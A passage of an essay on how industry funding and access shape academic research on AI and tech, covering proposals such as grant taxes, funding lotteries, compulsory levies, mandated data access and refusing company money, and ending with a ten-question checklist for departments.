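A company may reasonably want a month or two to check a draft for trade secrets, but it should not be able to extend the delay or apply it to warnings about danger. Even a contract clause with these limits does not help an academic who is too cautious to write the paper, and it gives her little protection if her university will not pay for a lawyer.

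Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, suggests a separate review track for papers that expose wrongdoing. Conferences would pay reviewers to judge these papers carefully, because a false accusation does damage, and quickly, because a year's delay can make a true one useless. He also points out that some people who write such papers are in effect whistleblowers and may need anonymity that ordinary publication doesn't offer.

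Kirkham, a computer scientist at Monash University, also wants companies to fund organisations instead of named people. This protects the choice of research question, because a company cannot easily practise industrial selection if it cannot pick the professor. It also removes some of the prestige of winning a Google or Microsoft award. But the head of department then decides who gets the money, and may be more anxious to please the donor than the professor would have been. The arrangement works better if reviewers from outside the department choose among anonymous proposals, as Kirkham also recommends.

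### Taxing company grants

Kirkham's most original proposal is for universities to tax company grants heavily and spend the proceeds on other academics' research in areas that companies neglect. He argues that universities often subsidise company grants instead. A department may top up a small grant from Facebook until it pays for a whole doctorate, so the company steers a student's work while paying only part of the cost. He would forbid this kind of matching.

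The earlier example of ten laboratories gives an idea of how large the tax would have to be. A company paid for 100 extra studies at the five laboratories that found harm less often, which cut the share of all studies finding harm from 50% to 45%. If the university had taken a fifth of the money and given it to the other five, the share would have been 47%. If it had taken half, the share would have stayed at 50%. If it had taken half but split that half evenly among all ten, the share would have been 47.5%.

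These figures assume that the company gives the same amount no matter how much the university takes. A company that expects the university to take half its grant may go to a university with no tax, or do the research itself. A tax would therefore work best if many universities adopted it together. The administration might also come to rely on the revenue, and then everyone at the university would have a reason to want more company grants.

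A cheaper reform is to stop counting company grants when judging academics' performance. Kirkham would also stop counting public grants that academics win with help from a company partner, and would give less weight in promotions to papers that rely on company resources. This protects academics' choice of research questions by removing one reason to court companies. It also addresses the pressure that Berman and colleagues' interviewees described, much of which came from universities. It can't remove the advantage that the money buys, because a professor with two extra students will publish more, and a promotion committee will notice the papers even if it ignores the grant. Discounting papers that rely on company resources could also punish an academic who used company data to show that the company's product was harmful.

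Kirkham offers these ideas for debate and reports no trial of them. Universities could run one fairly easily by changing the promotion rules in some departments and comparing what people there choose to study over the next few years.

### Lotteries

A lottery protects researchers' choice of question from the preferences of whoever would otherwise pick the winners. Random funding also did well in one of the simulations of industrial selection. Real lotteries usually come after an ordinary review has removed the weak proposals. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for small grants for unusual ideas. It was the subject of a survey of applicants, which 39% of those invited answered. Of the respondents, 63% found the lottery acceptable for those grants, but only 40% wanted it for other kinds. Support was higher among those who had won. Most respondents had spent as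 much time as usual on their applications.

If the Alignment Project had drawn its 60 winners at random from its shortlist of 101 applicants, each would have had about a 59% chance. But UK AISI rejected seven out of eight applications before that stage, so most of the selection would still have depended on its judgement of what was relevant.

A lottery would also let a funder measure the effects of its money, which may be a better reason to hold one than fairness. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder that followed both groups could find out whether the funding kept people in AI safety or changed what they studied.

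### A compulsory levy

A levy makes companies pay whether or not they like the research, so it protects researchers' choice of question and their freedom to criticise. British gambling companies used to decide how much to donate to research and treatment. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a statutory levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of what they win from customers. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year, a fifth of which would go to research through UKRI. It is too early to know whether academics have become more critical of gambling companies as a result.

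An AI levy could raise a lot of money at a low rate. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, so a 0.1% levy on that spending would have raised about $44 million from Meta alone. By comparison, the paper reports that the American government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation during the four years of the Biden administration, or about $67 million a year.

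Taxing research spending would be a strange choice, because some of that spending pays for safety work. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem, but the money from either would pass through a government. A levy would not have saved the misinformation grants that the American government cancelled in 2025 unless the law had also barred politicians from cancelling them.

### Access that a company cannot withdraw

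Funding is of little use to researchers who can't access the systems they want to study. Companies have offered academics access on their own terms, with mixed results. Meta's data-sharing programme, Social Science One, kept researchers waiting for almost two years. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. The omission may have been an honest mistake, but nobody outside the company could have checked the data beforehand.

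In a later project on the 2020 American election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's appointed observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which the academics' first papers did not mention.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data instead. National regulators can approve academics who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Very large platforms and search engines must then give them the data they need to study certain risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act is therefore being enforced, but requests for non-public data had become possible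 only that October, and academics have no general right under the Act to examine the internals of an AI model.

For AI models, most proposals still rely on companies' consent. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. That would protect criticism, but it would not give researchers access to anything the company had not released. Kirkham proposes giving every qualified academic a right of access through an independent process, with safeguards for trade secrets. Until then, he wants conferences and journals to reject papers that depend on access other academics cannot get.

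His rule would put pressure on companies, but it would also exclude useful research. Conferences would have had to reject the study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, even though some of its results were awkward for OpenAI. A milder rule would let journals publish such studies if the authors explained what the company had chosen, withheld or seen first.

### Refusing company money

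Many universities refuse tobacco money, and some journals, including *PLoS Medicine* and *The BMJ*, refuse to publish research that tobacco companies paid for. Refusal protects all three freedoms from that funder, as long as other money is available.

Tobacco companies found a way round bans on their funding. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new non-profit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which would give grants for research. The deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said they would not take its money. A university that bans gifts from AI companies would likewise soon have to decide whether the OpenAI Foundation or the AI Safety Fund counts as a company.

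A complete ban also seems too broad for AI, because some research needs AI developers' knowledge and systems. Kirkham proposes a conditional ban, under which universities could refuse money from companies that do not respect academic freedom, and conferences could turn away those companies' researchers. His main example is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru. But a FAccT ban on papers by Google staff would also have excluded Gebru's, had she still worked there. FAccT chose to ban only sponsorship, which punishes the company without excluding its employees' research.

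### A checklist for a department

A department that receives an offer of a chair or studentships could ask these questions before it accepts.

1. Would we choose this field if the money were our own? If not, ask the donor to widen the title, because the field of a permanent chair will outlast the professor and perhaps the company.
2. Does the gift pay for an additional person? Get the dean to confirm this in writing, and to name who will pay the salary if the gift runs out.
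3. Who chooses the professor or student? The donor should have no seat on the committee and no veto over a successor.
4. Will the full cost of each doctorate be in the university's account before the student starts? If not, the university should promise to cover the rest.
5. How long can the donor delay a paper, and on what grounds? Sixty days to remove trade secrets is reasonable. Warnings about danger should need no delay.
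6. Will the company see the results before the researchers do, and can it then end the project?
7. If the work depends on a particular model or dataset, will access last until the thesis is finished, whatever the student publishes? Can she check that the data are complete?
8. Who else at the university is asking this donor for money? The department should know before one of its members criticises the company.
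9. Can we publish the whole agreement and tell every student where her stipend comes from?
10. Whom does a student call if she wants to publish something that will anger the donor? It should be somebody outside the department who can pay for legal advice and find replacement funding.

Few departments will get everything they ask for. They can compromise on the post's title or how long the funding lasts, but should turn down a donor who insists on choosing who is appointed or on being able to block publication of a paper.
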